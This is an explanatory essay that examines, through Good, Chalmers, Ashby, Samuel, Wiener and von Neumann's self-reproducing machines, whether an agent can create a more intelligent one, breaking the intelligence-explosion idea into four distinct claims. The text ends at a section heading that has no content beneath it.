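# Can created agents be more intelligent than their creators? Skepticism about the intelligence explosion

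## The question and the four claims inside it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which one agent creates a more intelligent agent, which creates a more intelligent one, until the latest agents far surpass the first. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The idea depends on agents being able to create agents more intelligent than themselves. If agent A writes agent B, B writes C, and C writes D, can intelligence rise from A to D, or does each agent fall short of the one that wrote it?

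An agent here is any person or program that can pursue goals or draw conclusions. An agent that creates another is its parent, and the created agent is the child. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), the mathematician Samuel Allen Alexander uses both words for machines that program other machines. A line is a sequence of agents, such as A, B, C and D, in which each agent creates the next.

Many lines take in information from outside. If B reads a library or runs experiments after A has finished writing B, it may come to surpass A through knowledge that A never had. A closed line takes in no outside information after its first member, so later agents have only what the first one contained and whatever they can work out from it. An argument that a parent cannot give what it lacks has some force against a closed line, but much less against a child that can get the missing thing elsewhere.

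With these terms, an intelligence explosion can be defined more precisely as a series of agents, each more intelligent than the last, whose intelligence rises far and fast. As a standard for "far", the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggests, in *The Singularity*, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Many writers, including Chalmers, call an intelligence explosion the singularity, and in a later reply to commentators Chalmers offers the two terms as synonyms. Others use "singularity" more strictly. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) defines a singularity as infinite change in finite time, and an intelligence explosion as only a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond human level. Some uses are looser. A post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a nonprofit that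 studies advanced AI, describes three schools of thought about the singularity, only one of which concerns an intelligence explosion. The "accelerating change" school, for instance, holds that technological change feeds on itself, which could be true even if no agent ever built a better agent.

### Self-modification

The question also seems to cover a program that rewrites its own code, even though no second agent obviously appears. Suppose program A writes an improved version of itself to a new file, starts it and deletes the old file. A could instead overwrite its own file with the improved version and restart. The same program is running at the end either way, so it would be odd if the limits on its intelligence depended on which procedure A chose.

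Self-modification counts as creation, with the modified agent as the child and the earlier version as the parent. Alexander likewise treats the original agent as one that its modified successor has replaced. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also groups an AI that improves its own files with an AI that builds a wholly new system. Someone who accepts that no agent can create a better one must therefore also accept that no agent can improve itself.

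### Four claims that people run together

The sentence "machines could build ever more intelligent machines" can mean several things, and it helps to give each its own name.

- The one-step claim: some agent can create a child more intelligent than itself.
- The every-step claim: each agent in the line can create a child more intelligent than itself.
- The no-ceiling claim: intelligence along the line eventually passes any level one cares to name.
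- The speed claim: the rise takes little time, decades or less rather than millennia.

Notation from Chalmers makes the differences exact. Let G(x) be the amount of some ability that agent x has, and G′(x) the highest amount that x can give to an agent it creates. The one-step claim holds that G′(x) > G(x) for at least one agent x. The every-step claim holds that G′(x) > G(x) for every agent x in the line. The no-ceiling claim holds that for any number L, some member of the line has G(x) > L. Only the speed claim also requires a measure of time.

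The word "can" in the first two claims refers to capacity. An agent able to create a better one might choose not to, or a war might destroy it first. Chalmers calls such obstacles defeaters and thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely one. Defeaters could prevent an intelligence explosion even if one is possible.

The other three claims all require the one-step claim, because intelligence can't rise along a line of agents unless some child surpasses its parent. A proof that no child can do this would therefore refute the other three as well. The one-step claim alone would establish very little, though, because B might surpass A and still be unable to write anything better than itself.

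The every-step claim also doesn't imply the no-ceiling claim. Suppose A scores 100, B scores 110, C scores 115 and D scores 117.5, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every child surpasses its parent, but none ever reaches 120. The no-ceiling claim doesn't imply the every-step claim either. A line that scores 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, 5, 4, 6 and so on will eventually pass any number, although every second child scores lower than its parent. If the parents of those weaker children could not have done better, the every-step claim is false of this line even though it has no ceiling.

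An intelligence explosion does not require the claim that intelligence has no ceiling. Chalmers points out that the improvement need only continue for a limited number of generations, perhaps a hundred, provided that the gains add up to superintelligence. Ord similarly notes that a model of explosive growth can fit a long stretch of the real path even if the path levels off many orders of magnitude above its start. The objection that physics must impose some limit on intelligence is therefore weak. Hardly anyone denies that there is a limit, and what matters is how far intelligence can rise before reaching it.

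A line of agents can improve without limit and still improve very slowly. In Ord's example, the nth generation adds 1/n to the score. The gains shrink towards zero but their sum has no upper bound, and the first ten points take more than 12,000 generations.

How long that is in years depends on what Ord calls the generation time, which is how long it takes to go once around the loop from parent to child. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes between loops that improve software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays because a new generation only requires training a new model, while better chip production may require new factories. The same gain per generation could therefore produce a fast rise through one loop and a slow one through another.

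The size of the gains and the pace of the generations are separate matters, as the strict singularity (infinite intelligence in finite time) shows. If each generation takes one year, only finitely many fit into any finite stretch of time, so no finite gain per generation, however large, will produce a singularity. But if the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years, and a gain of a single point in each is enough. Ord proves that in a model with discrete generations, a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. He thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could shrink towards zero, which is a reason to doubt the strict singularity but not to doubt a very steep rise.

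A rise in intelligence can also be fast and end early. Hutter imagines a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe games. A program can learn an optimal strategy by playing against itself, and after that no child can play better than its parent, however fast its hardware.

### More intelligent by what measure?

So far "more intelligent" has meant a higher score on an unspecified measure. A child may be faster than its parent, win more games, know more theorems or have a longer description, and an agent can gain in one of these respects while losing in another.

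An engineer can design a pocket calculator that multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than the engineer does. The one-step claim is therefore true when measured by arithmetic, but it is not very interesting. The calculator has no skill at designing calculators, and since it creates nothing, the line ends with it. A line can keep rising only if the ability that grows helps an agent create agents with more of that same ability. Chalmers calls such an ability self-amplifying and suggests programming skill as a candidate. Whether the things people care about, such as skill in science, would rise along with it is a separate question.

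The most troublesome question is whether speed counts as intelligence. Hutter asks whether, of two programs that give the same answers to the same inputs, the faster one is more intelligent, and observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. Chalmers stipulates that extra speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. That seems right for the question of whether a child can exceed its parent, though in practice a mind that did a year's thinking in an hour would be formidable. Alexander allows that a child could be too fast for its parent to feasibly simulate, and better at practical problems, yet know less mathematics.

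Description length is an easier measure to dismiss. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Adding a million random digits to a chess program, in a place where the program never reads them, raises its Kolmogorov complexity by roughly the length of those digits but doesn't change how it plays.

People who agree on which of two agents is more intelligent can still disagree about what scores to give them. Chalmers notes that if the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. For example, a line of agents that scores 100, 200, 400 and 800 appears to take off, but on a logarithmic scale it rises in equal steps. Hutter gives an example in which rescaling makes bounded progress look like an explosion. If perfect chess scores 1, a line of programs can approach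 1 without passing it. Replacing each program's score I with 1/(1 − I) makes the scores climb towards infinity, although no program plays any differently. This sort of rescaling doesn't affect the one-step and every-step claims, because they depend only on which agent ranks above which. It may affect the no-ceiling and speed claims, so anyone who makes them needs to give some reason to prefer one scale to another.

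Some measures of intelligence settle the no-ceiling claim by definition. Hutter describes one he developed with Shane Legg, which scores every agent between 0 and 1 by how well it achieves goals across a wide range of environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can fully implement, has the top score. The scale therefore has a ceiling, though agents can keep getting closer to it forever.

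If intelligence is scored with ordinary numbers, a sequence of agents that each score at least one point more than the last must eventually overtake every agent with a finite score. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, sees no reason why intelligence should behave like this. He imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing sub-agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last, while deliberately keeping them all less intelligent than itself. Ordinals, which are numbers that mark places in an order, can describe this case because they continue past all the finite numbers. The sequence 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on goes up forever, and the ordinal ω lies above all of it. Alexander therefore scores an agent by the ordinals for which it knows a notation.

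### Who denies what

The most sweeping view in the debate is that a creation is always less intelligent than its creator. If this view is right, the one-step claim is false, and so are the other three.

According to a view that comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, the answer depends on a threshold of complexity. Machines below the threshold can build only machines simpler than themselves, so the one-step claim is false for them. Machines above it can build machines that are as complex as themselves or more complex.

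Good's view is that each generation can improve on the last. It includes the one-step and every-step claims, and its defenders usually also accept the speed claim.

On a more cautious view, the gains continue but get smaller with each generation. People who hold this view can accept that every agent is more intelligent than its creator and still deny that later agents will be far more intelligent than the first, or that such agents will arrive soon. But they need to specify how quickly the gains shrink, because if the nth generation gains 1/n, the gains shrink but their sum still grows without limit.

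The formal result is Alexander's theorem that, by his ordinal measure, a truthful agent ranks strictly above any truthful agent it creates if it knows the new agent's code and knows that the new agent is truthful. The one-step claim is therefore false by that measure when those conditions hold.

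## The view that a creation falls short of its creator

In the second book of the *Odyssey*, the goddess Athena tells Odysseus's son Telemachus that few sons equal their fathers, most are worse, and a few are better. Alexander uses the line as an epigraph for his discussion of the intelligence explosion, in a translation that leaves out the few who are better. One better son would be enough to make the one-step claim true of fathers and sons.

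The line is weak evidence about creators in general, because a father doesn't design his son and half of the son's genes come from his mother. But the children of outstanding people do tend to be less outstanding than their parents. Whether this supports the view that creations fall short of their creators depends on why it happens.

### Why the sons of great men disappoint

Suppose, for illustration, that scores for some talent form a bell curve and that the scores of fathers and sons correlate at 0.5. Fathers two standard deviations above average, roughly the top 2%, will have sons who average one standard deviation above. The sons' scores vary around that figure with a standard deviation of about 0.87, so about 88% of them fall short of their fathers, which makes Athena's remark accurate for a man like Odysseus.

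Yet the population isn't getting worse. A father two standard deviations below average has sons who average only one below, and 88% of them surpass him. Across all families, half of the sons surpass their fathers, and the sons have the same average and spread as the fathers. The same pattern appears when one starts with the sons. Those who are two standard deviations above average have fathers who average only one above, so someone who looked up the fathers of famous sons would conclude that talent was rising fast. This effect, which statisticians call regression to the mean, appears whenever one starts from an exceptional person and looks at that person's relatives, so it is not evidence of a general decline from parent to child.

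Now suppose that the outstanding father has 20 sons, whose scores vary independently around the family average. The chance that at least one exceeds him is about 93%. (Real brothers share a mother and a home, which makes them more alike and the chance lower.) On average the best of the 20 would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the population's average. A father can't do much with this variation, but a programmer can generate 20 versions of a program, test them all and keep the best. The programmer only has to be able to recognise a better program, not know how to write one on purpose.

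Repeating the procedure brings smaller and smaller gains. If the best son has 20 sons of his own, the best of those averages about 2.9, the best in the next generation about 3.1, and the line levels off near 3.2. The further a father is above average, the further his sons fall back, until the fall cancels the gain from choosing the best son. With 100 sons in each generation, the line levels off at about 4.3. This levelling off depends on every generation falling back towards the same fixed average. A breeder who chose the mothers as carefully as the fathers would raise the average itself, and the line could keep climbing.

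### The argument that a maker cannot give what it lacks

The claim that a creation *must* fall short of its creator needs an argument, because facts about averages can't establish it. The parts of that argument appear in the work of three writers, each of whom was trying to prove something else.

The oldest part of this view is René Descartes's principle, in the Third Meditation (1641), that the total cause of a thing must contain at least as much reality as the thing itself. He argues that an effect can get its reality only from its cause. A stone, in his example, can begin to exist only if its cause already contains everything in the stone, in the same form or a higher one. Descartes used the principle to argue that God exists, since he had an idea of an infinite being and thought that no finite mind could have been its source. Applied to machines, the same reasoning suggests that an intelligent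 machine must have come from something at least as intelligent.

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine has no pretensions to originate anything, and can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. If so, any skill it displayed would be one that somebody already understood well enough to spell out.

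The logician Kurt Gödel supplied the third part in a 1951 lecture, saying that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures", because they have only the properties he gave them. Gödel was arguing that mathematics is not a human invention. If people had made the numbers, he thought, they could know every truth about them. Alexander quotes the remark as anticipating his own argument about machines that design machines.

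Put together, these remarks yield an argument against the one-step claim:

1. Whatever makes a child intelligent must have come from somewhere.
2. It can only have come from the parent.
3. A parent can't give what it doesn't have.
4. So a child has no intelligence that its parent lacks.

The argument is most convincing when the child is an ordinary computer program. Somebody typed every line, and the program does only what those lines specify. If it does something clever, it is natural to credit the person who wrote it. The third premise also seems obviously true, like the claim that nobody can teach Greek without knowing some.

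Even if the argument works, a child could still equal its parent. A program that prints an exact copy of its own code creates a child as intelligent as itself, so not every creation is inferior. To show that a creation is worse than its creator, rather than merely no better, a defender of the view has to add that something is lost in the process. That is plausible for human designers, who can seldom explain everything they know how to do. But if creations were never better than their creators, that would already rule out an intelligence explosion.

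The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which the three writers support less than they seem to. Descartes speaks of the *total* cause. His critics objected that living things such as flies and plants come from sun, rain and earth, which are not alive. He answered that if living things did have some perfection that sun, rain and earth lack, then these could not be their total cause. Someone whose program turns out to be cleverer than its programmer can likewise say that the programmer wasn't the total cause. Descartes's scale of reality is also too coarse to rank minds. It places an infinite substance above finite ones, and finite substances above their qualities, so a dull person and a brilliant person are on the same level.

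In the same lecture, Gödel considered the objection that people build machines without being able to predict everything the machines will do. He replied that engineers build from material they find rather than creating from nothing. His remark about the all-knowing creator therefore applies to a maker who supplies everything, which by his own account engineers don't do.

Lovelace's remark is true if it means that people must know how to order the engine to perform its steps, but false if it means that they must know what the steps will produce. One can order a machine to search for something without knowing what it will find. According to an article reprinted in Creative Computing (1977), a computer that thinks, learns and creates will do so because of its program, but its behaviour can still be more intelligent than the programmer's. Such a program would respond to clues from its surroundings,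 diagnose its own failures and make changes to do better.

### Ashby on selection

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby addressed the argument in a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* It appears in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of his collected writings that also includes his later paper *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*. According to the chapter's introduction, the chess question stands for the broader question of whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. The argument from design for the existence of God rests on the assumption that it can't.

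Ashby asks whether a machine could arrive at a better strategy than its designer could give it. He leaves out machines that win by brute calculation, because a machine might win every game by working through more positions than its designer had time for, while following a method the designer fully understood.

He answers that the designer can leave the strategy open and let chance and experience fill it in. The machine varies its play at random, keeping the variations that lead to wins and dropping those that lead to losses. The random variation supplies strategies that the designer would never have thought of. According to the introduction, the true designer of such a machine is the human designer together with the environment that sends it information.

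*Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* explains why Ashby considered selection so important. He argues that new ideas are easy to produce. The left and right turns a molecule makes as it collides with others can be read as a binary code. A short trigonometric identity takes about 73 binary symbols, and Ashby calculates that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce that sequence more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child who doodles at random will also write the identity eventually. But the air and the child produce false equations just as readily, and a mathematician adds the ability to reject them.

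Ashby then considers the objection that a device built by a designer "can select only what he has made it to select", and so can do no more than the designer can. He compares the critic who raises it to a medieval engineer who knows that no lever or pulley gives out more work than a person puts in, and infers that no machine could ever amplify human strength. The engineer is right about levers, but a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running. Energy is conserved throughout, but the stoker's strength is amplified because the small amount of energy he uses releases a large amount already in the coal.

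Selection can also work in two stages, with a small selection bringing about a much larger one. In one of Ashby's examples, a man who knows of two plumbers, Brown and Green, makes a one-bit selection when he decides to telephone Green. His secretary then picks Green's number out of a directory of 50,000, a selection of 15.6 bits.

The example also shows that bits are a poor measure of intelligence. Looking up a number does not make the secretary more intelligent than the employer, and if bits measured intelligence, a big enough garden sieve would be more intelligent than a geologist. Ashby establishes that a process can select something its designer could not have selected. Whether the result counts as more intelligent depends on how hard it was to find and what it can do.

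Ashby had already built a machine that worked this way. The homeostat had four connected boxes, each affecting the others and each with a needle that could drift from its central position. When the needles drifted, another mechanism replaced the boxes' settings with new ones from a table of random numbers until all four needles were stable at the centre. The table allowed about 300,000 combinations, and Ashby had not worked out in advance which would restore stability. He answered the objection that the designer had still supplied the table by saying that a noisy vacuum tube could be used instead.

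But the designer did have to supply the test. The mechanism could stop at the right settings only because Ashby had built it to rest when the needles were central. He imagines a larger machine that searches for a way to organise a society. Its designer must also first specify what counts as success, such as fewer than 100,000 people unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week. The machine must also be able to detect whether a candidate meets those conditions, by trying it out in the world or in a model that behaves enough like the world. Random variation doesn't help a designer who can't specify success or can't build anything that detects it.

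The other difficulty is time. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts, each with 100 possible settings. Testing every combination would take far longer than the age of the universe, even for a machine that tried a million of them every microsecond. If each part could be tested separately, 100,000 trials would be enough, which at one per second would take a little over a day. Ashby thought that many real problems can be divided into parts this way, at least temporarily and in some places, though he admitted that nobody had yet explored the question adequately. Blind variation with a good test can therefore get past the designer's limits in principle, but in practice the problem must also allow the machine to make progress one piece at a time.

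### Samuel's checkers program

By the end of the 1950s, Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, had done for checkers what Ashby proposed for chess, by writing a program that improved with practice. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reports that a computer can learn to play a better game than the person who wrote its program in only 8 to 10 hours of playing time. Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete, partly redundant list of board features that might matter. He didn't tell it how much each feature counted, or even whether a feature was good or bad.

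The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), describes how a learning program of this kind works in *God and Golem, Inc*. The program scores each legal move by a weighted sum of features of the resulting position, then plays the move with the highest score. Wiener's example uses three features: command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. With weights of 10, 3 and 2, a move that gains one point of command scores 10 and beats a move that gains one point of mobility and two pieces, which scores 7. With weights of 9, 4 and 4, the scores are 9 and 12, so the program plays the second move instead. After a series of games, the program uses its record to shift the weights towards those that would have favoured the positions from won games. Wiener observes that such a machine continually turns itself into a different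 machine. If self-modification counts as creation, each version was created by the one before, and Samuel's program was a short series of agents that got better at checkers.

Samuel also tried a simpler method, rote learning, in which the program stored board positions it had met. After the program had played against itself and various people and studied games from books, it had about 53,000 positions in memory, and Samuel found it had become a "better-than-average novice". Rote learning helped most in the opening and the endgame, and least in the middle of the game, where the program could not direct its play towards a win.

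Wiener reports that Samuel, by his own account, was no checkers expert. His program beat him fairly consistently for a considerable period, but after some further instruction and practice he could win again. Samuel's 1967 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, describes a much stronger program that still could not outplay the masters.

The program no doubt won partly by the brute calculation that Ashby had ruled out, since it looked ahead through possible moves faster than any person could. But the computer was no faster after ten hours of play than at the start, so speed can't explain why the program improved. It improved because it found better weights, which Samuel didn't know. In checkers, then, the one-step claim is true. The program's victory is much weaker evidence for the every-step claim, because the program could change its weights but could not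 invent a better learning method or write another program.

### Wiener and Samuel disagree about what happened

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He thought that Samuel's program refuted this assumption. People who believed it, he wrote, also tended to believe that machines would always remain under human control, and so they dismissed the dangers. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this can make them both effective and dangerous.

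Wiener conceded that people may be unable, in principle, to build a machine whose behaviour they could never understand. But they might understand it only years or generations after the machine had acted, too late to stop a bad action.

Samuel disagreed, although Wiener's best example was Samuel's own program. In a reply published in *Science* that September, and excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

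Samuel's claim is surprising because he had lost to his own program, but he and Wiener were mostly talking about different things. Samuel's point is about purposes. The program tried to win at checkers because he had told it to, and it never developed any other goal. Wiener's point is about ability and foresight. Samuel had not put in the weights that beat him, and couldn't have, because he didn't know them. Both can be right, since a machine might have only the goals its maker gave it and still pursue them far better than its maker could. Wiener's point is the relevant one here because whether a child can be more intelligent than its parent is a question about ability.

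Wiener returned to the dispute in *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he asks whether any creator can play a significant game with its own creature, as God does with the Devil in the Book of Job. He grants that in one sense Samuel built all of the machine's unexpected intelligence into it. But if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, Wiener argues, he should have beaten it easily. This goes slightly too far, since two perfect tic-tac-toe players can foresee each other's replies and still only draw. But anyone who can foresee a program's move in any given position can make that move too, and so can play at least as well as the program. Since Samuel didn't play as well as his program, he couldn't foresee its moves.

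Samuel still rejected Wiener's worries in 1981, long after Wiener's death. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he described Wiener's later fears about automation as almost paranoid and largely unjustified. He also criticised an earlier paper of Wiener's for underrating computers by treating tasks that were difficult for them as impossible.

### Which premise fails

The second premise is false. Samuel's program got its rules and features from Samuel, but it learned what the features were worth from games, some played against other people and some taken from books. The homeostat got its settings from a table of random numbers and tried them until it found ones that worked. In both cases, the child's abilities came only partly from its parent.

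Even for a closed line, in which nothing comes in from outside after the first agent, the argument has a problem, because its third premise depends on what it means to "have" something. In Hutter's example, a program that knows only the rules of tic-tac-toe can work out an optimal strategy by playing against itself. The person who typed in the rules has that strategy in the sense that it follows from the rules, but may still lose every game. If having something only means knowing facts from which it follows, the third premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't prevent a child from being far better than its parent at drawing out what follows. If having something means being able to use it, the conclusion would seriously undermine the one-step claim, but the third premise is false.

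Part of the argument is sound. A child's abilities must come from somewhere, and if they didn't come from the parent, one can ask which observations, trials or calculations produced them. The argument is therefore a useful check on any account in which machines improve with nothing to learn from and no way to tell better from worse. It also applies well to machines that can't vary their products or test them. An ordinary machine tool makes only things simpler than itself, so it falls below von Neumann's threshold.

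Gödel's remark still holds in conditional form. If a creator knew everything about its creation, including everything the creation would ever conclude, the creation could hardly know more than its creator. Samuel knew his program's code, but not how ten hours of checkers would change the program. Alexander's theorem concerns creators who also know that everything their child comes to believe is true.

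## The view that decline turns into growth above a threshold of complexity

A machine tool is usually more complicated than the things it makes. Living things, however, have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods some have had far more complicated descendants. The mathematician John von Neumann tried to explain this difference in lectures in 1948 and 1949. He concluded that machines below a threshold of complexity can make only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can make machines that are equally or more complicated.

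Von Neumann sets out the case for decline in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the published version of a September 1948 lecture. An automaton is a machine that works by fixed rules. If automaton A can build automaton B, then A must in some way contain a complete description of B. A also needs equipment to read the description and build B. So A seems to contain everything in B, plus the equipment.

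To illustrate how quickly a line would run down, suppose the equipment takes 3,000 parts and describing a machine takes as many parts as the machine has. A machine of 10,000 parts then has room to describe a child of 7,000. That child can describe one of 4,000, which can describe one of 1,000. The last machine is too small to hold the equipment, so it can't build anything.

Evolution shows that this reasoning is flawed, but not where the mistake is. Von Neumann thought people understood organisms too poorly to find the mistake by studying them, so he studied an imaginary machine whose every part he could specify.

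### A machine with a description of itself

The machine floats in a reservoir that holds an unlimited supply of parts, of about a dozen kinds, and it works by picking parts up and joining them together. It has three devices:

- The constructor reads a description of any machine, written in a code that is itself made of parts, and builds that machine.
- The copier duplicates any description without interpreting it.
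- The controller sets the other two to work in the right order, puts the duplicate description into the new machine and releases it.

Von Neumann modelled the constructor on Alan Turing's universal machine, a computing machine that can imitate any other given a description of it. Similarly, the constructor can build any machine from a description. It can build a machine larger than itself, but this doesn't yet refute the case for decline because, as von Neumann points out, the description would presumably have to be larger still. The copier can also produce something bigger than itself, but only from an original as big as the copy.

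The decisive step is to give the three devices a description of themselves. The constructor reads it and builds a second constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller inserts the duplicate into the new set of devices and separates that set from the original. The child is identical to its parent, including the description, and can repeat the process.

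The description covers only the three devices and not itself, which avoids an endless series of descriptions of descriptions. The parent builds the child's devices by following the description, and it gives the child a description by copying its own, which doesn't require interpreting it. The case for decline left out this possibility. A parent does need both equipment and a description, but it can give its child both if the description is of that equipment.

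The same arrangement allows a child to do something its parent can't. Besides the three devices, the description can cover any further device F. A machine with this description reproduces itself and also makes an F. If F is a bench that cuts one size of screw, and a copying error changes its description to that of a bench that cuts two sizes, the child will make the better bench. It will also pass the change on, since its copier duplicates the altered description.

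Most errors have worse results. An error in the part of the description that covers the constructor, copier or controller will usually leave the child unable to reproduce. Damage to the parent's body, such as a bent girder, doesn't change the description passed to the child. Five years before biologists knew the structure of DNA, von Neumann compared the description to a gene, though he thought a real gene probably gives only general cues, not a complete plan.

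### What von Neumann claimed and what he showed

In his 1949 lectures, von Neumann described a threshold of complication above which machines need not build machines simpler than themselves. He defined it as a minimum number of parts, which he guessed would run into the millions. He said that above this size the building of machines by machines, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", which anticipated the language of the later debate about AI (quoted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*).

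He admitted that he had no definition of complication. He described it as the potential to do difficult and involved things, which is close to what people mean by ability. But he also spoke of it as a count of parts, which he called the crudest possible standard. A thing can have many parts and no ability to build anything, like a heap of a million loose girders.

Von Neumann's design shows that some machines can avoid decline. A threshold in the ordinary sense would require that every machine below some size must decline and that every larger one can avoid it, and the design shows neither. Even small things can reproduce in a limited sense. A growing crystal extends its own pattern, and von Neumann excluded crystals only by adding a requirement that a self-reproducing machine be able to pass on mutations.

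The size of any threshold also depends on what one counts as a part. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring it by the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing machine, and they give the example of a one-line Python program that prints its own code. The program can be so short because the Python interpreter supplies most of the machinery it needs. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) considers machines that live on a grid of cells, as those in von Neumann's later work did. It argues that any definition of self-reproduction will fail if it ignores the information that the grid's rules supply. A threshold of complexity therefore depends on the machine's surroundings as well as the machine itself.

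Barry McMullin, a researcher in artificial life, has argued that von Neumann was trying to explain how complexity can grow, and that the many accounts that treat his design as a proof that a machine can copy itself miss this. A machine that made only exact copies would never have a more complex descendant. On McMullin's reading, the achievement is a family of self-reproducing machines, which share a constructor, copier and controller and differ in what else their descriptions contain. The extra device F can be a single girder or an entire factory, so there is no limit to how complex machines in the family can be, and mutations can turn one member into another. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, likewise notes that some reviews neglect von Neumann's interest in evolution.

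McMullin's reading makes the result more relevant to an intelligence explosion, but a path from simple machines to complex ones may exist without any line of machines following it. According to *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), a capacity for heritable mutation need not lead to greater complexity, or to any evolution at all, and von Neumann's example contains no source of variation. The improvement in the screw-bench example came from a copying error. For such improvements to accumulate, something must supply the errors and, as Ashby argued, select the few that help.

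### Generation rank

Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011) made the threshold exact in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems* by replacing complication with a quantity they call generation rank. Menezes and Kabamba (2008) give the definitions in *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems*, a report on how to start a colony of self-reproducing robots in space.

They begin with a set of machines, a set of resources and a rule that determines what each machine makes from each resource. M₀ is the set of all the machines. M₁ contains those that can make a machine, M₂ those that can make a machine in M₁, M₃ those that can make a machine in M₂, and so on. A machine has rank i if it belongs to Mᵢ but not to Mᵢ₊₁, so its rank is the greatest number of further generations it can start. A machine that belongs to every one of these sets has full rank.

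A workshop might have three kinds of machine. A drill makes only brackets, which are not machines, so its rank is 0. A robot makes drills, so its rank is 1. A factory makes robots and other factories, so it can start an endless line of machines and has full rank.

A machine below full rank can only make machines of lower rank than its own. If a machine of rank 3 could make a child of rank 3, the child could start three more generations, so the parent could start four, and its rank would be at least 4, not 3. A line that drops below full rank therefore can't return to it. A machine of full rank can make a child of full rank, though it can also make machines of lower rank, as the factory does when it makes a robot.

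The threshold is the number i at which the sets stop shrinking. In the workshop, M₂ and M₃ both contain only the factory, so the threshold is 2 and the factory meets it. If the factory loses the ability to make factories, it can still start two generations, but M₃ is empty, so the threshold rises to 3 and no machine in the workshop meets it. The threshold for escaping decline thus depends on the whole collection of machines and resources, as von Neumann's critical size depended on the choice of parts.

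Kabamba and colleagues prove that a machine can avoid degenerate descendants if and only if its rank meets the threshold. The theorem is precise, but for a finite collection of machines it nearly follows from the definitions, because meeting the threshold just means being able to start an endless line of descendants. The theory captures von Neumann's idea that some machines escape decline, but not his idea that their descendants can surpass them. A child's rank never exceeds its parent's, so if rank measured intelligence, the one-step claim would be false by definition.

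A line can even keep its full rank while its members dwindle. Gitik (2018), in *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View*, gives an example in which the machines are polynomials and each one produces its derivative. The polynomial t³ produces 3t², which produces 6t, then 6, then 0, and 0 produces 0 forever. Since the line never ends, t³ has full rank, even though every descendant from the fourth generation on is zero.

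Infinite collections raise a different difficulty. Suppose a machine can make a child of any finite rank, but no child of full rank. It belongs to every Mᵢ, so it has full rank by the definition. But every line of descendants it starts will die out. Its natural rank would be the ordinal ω, which is above every finite rank, much as Alexander's master agent is above all its sub-agents.

Kabamba and colleagues also tested their theory on a simulated robot arm that moves in a plane with two degrees of freedom. The arm reproduces by picking up the components of another arm and setting them in place, and it succeeds if they end up within tolerance. Small errors in one generation produced larger errors in the next, until reproduction failed. When the arms could sense and correct their errors, reproduction continued. The calculated thresholds agreed with both outcomes. Decline in this case came from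 the buildup of uncorrected errors, not from a limit on what a maker can give.

### How much complexity a closed line can gain

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, is another way to make von Neumann's puzzle precise. By this measure, growth in complexity is limited in a deterministic line of machines with no outside input, but decline is not inevitable and there is no threshold above which it turns into growth.

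Let A₀ be the first agent and Aₙ its nth descendant. The code of A₀ determines the code of A₁, which determines the code of A₂, and so on. (If an agent also hands on stored data, count that as part of the code.) Anyone who has A₀ can therefore recover Aₙ by running the line forward and stopping after n generations. A program that does this needs only three ingredients: the shortest program for A₀, the number n, and a fixed routine that runs each agent until it outputs its child. The shortest program for Aₙ can't be longer than this one. So, writing K for Kolmogorov complexity,

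K(Aₙ) ≤ K(A₀) + K(n) + c,

where c is the length of the routine. It is the same for every line and every n.

Writing the number n takes few bits. A million takes 20 binary digits, plus about a dozen more to mark where the number ends, so after a million generations the complexity of the line can have risen by about 32 bits plus the constant. For comparison, three typed letters take up 24 bits. A billion generations would need only ten more binary digits than a million. These small gains are not guaranteed, because the formula sets only an upper limit and a line can also lose complexity.

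An engineer could design a self-reproducing machine that adds one girder to the description of each child. Its millionth descendant would have a million extra girders, so by von Neumann's crude standard of counting parts, it would be far more complex than the original. But its Kolmogorov complexity would be hardly any higher, because "the original machine plus a million girders" is a short description.

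### Why the limit does not cap ability

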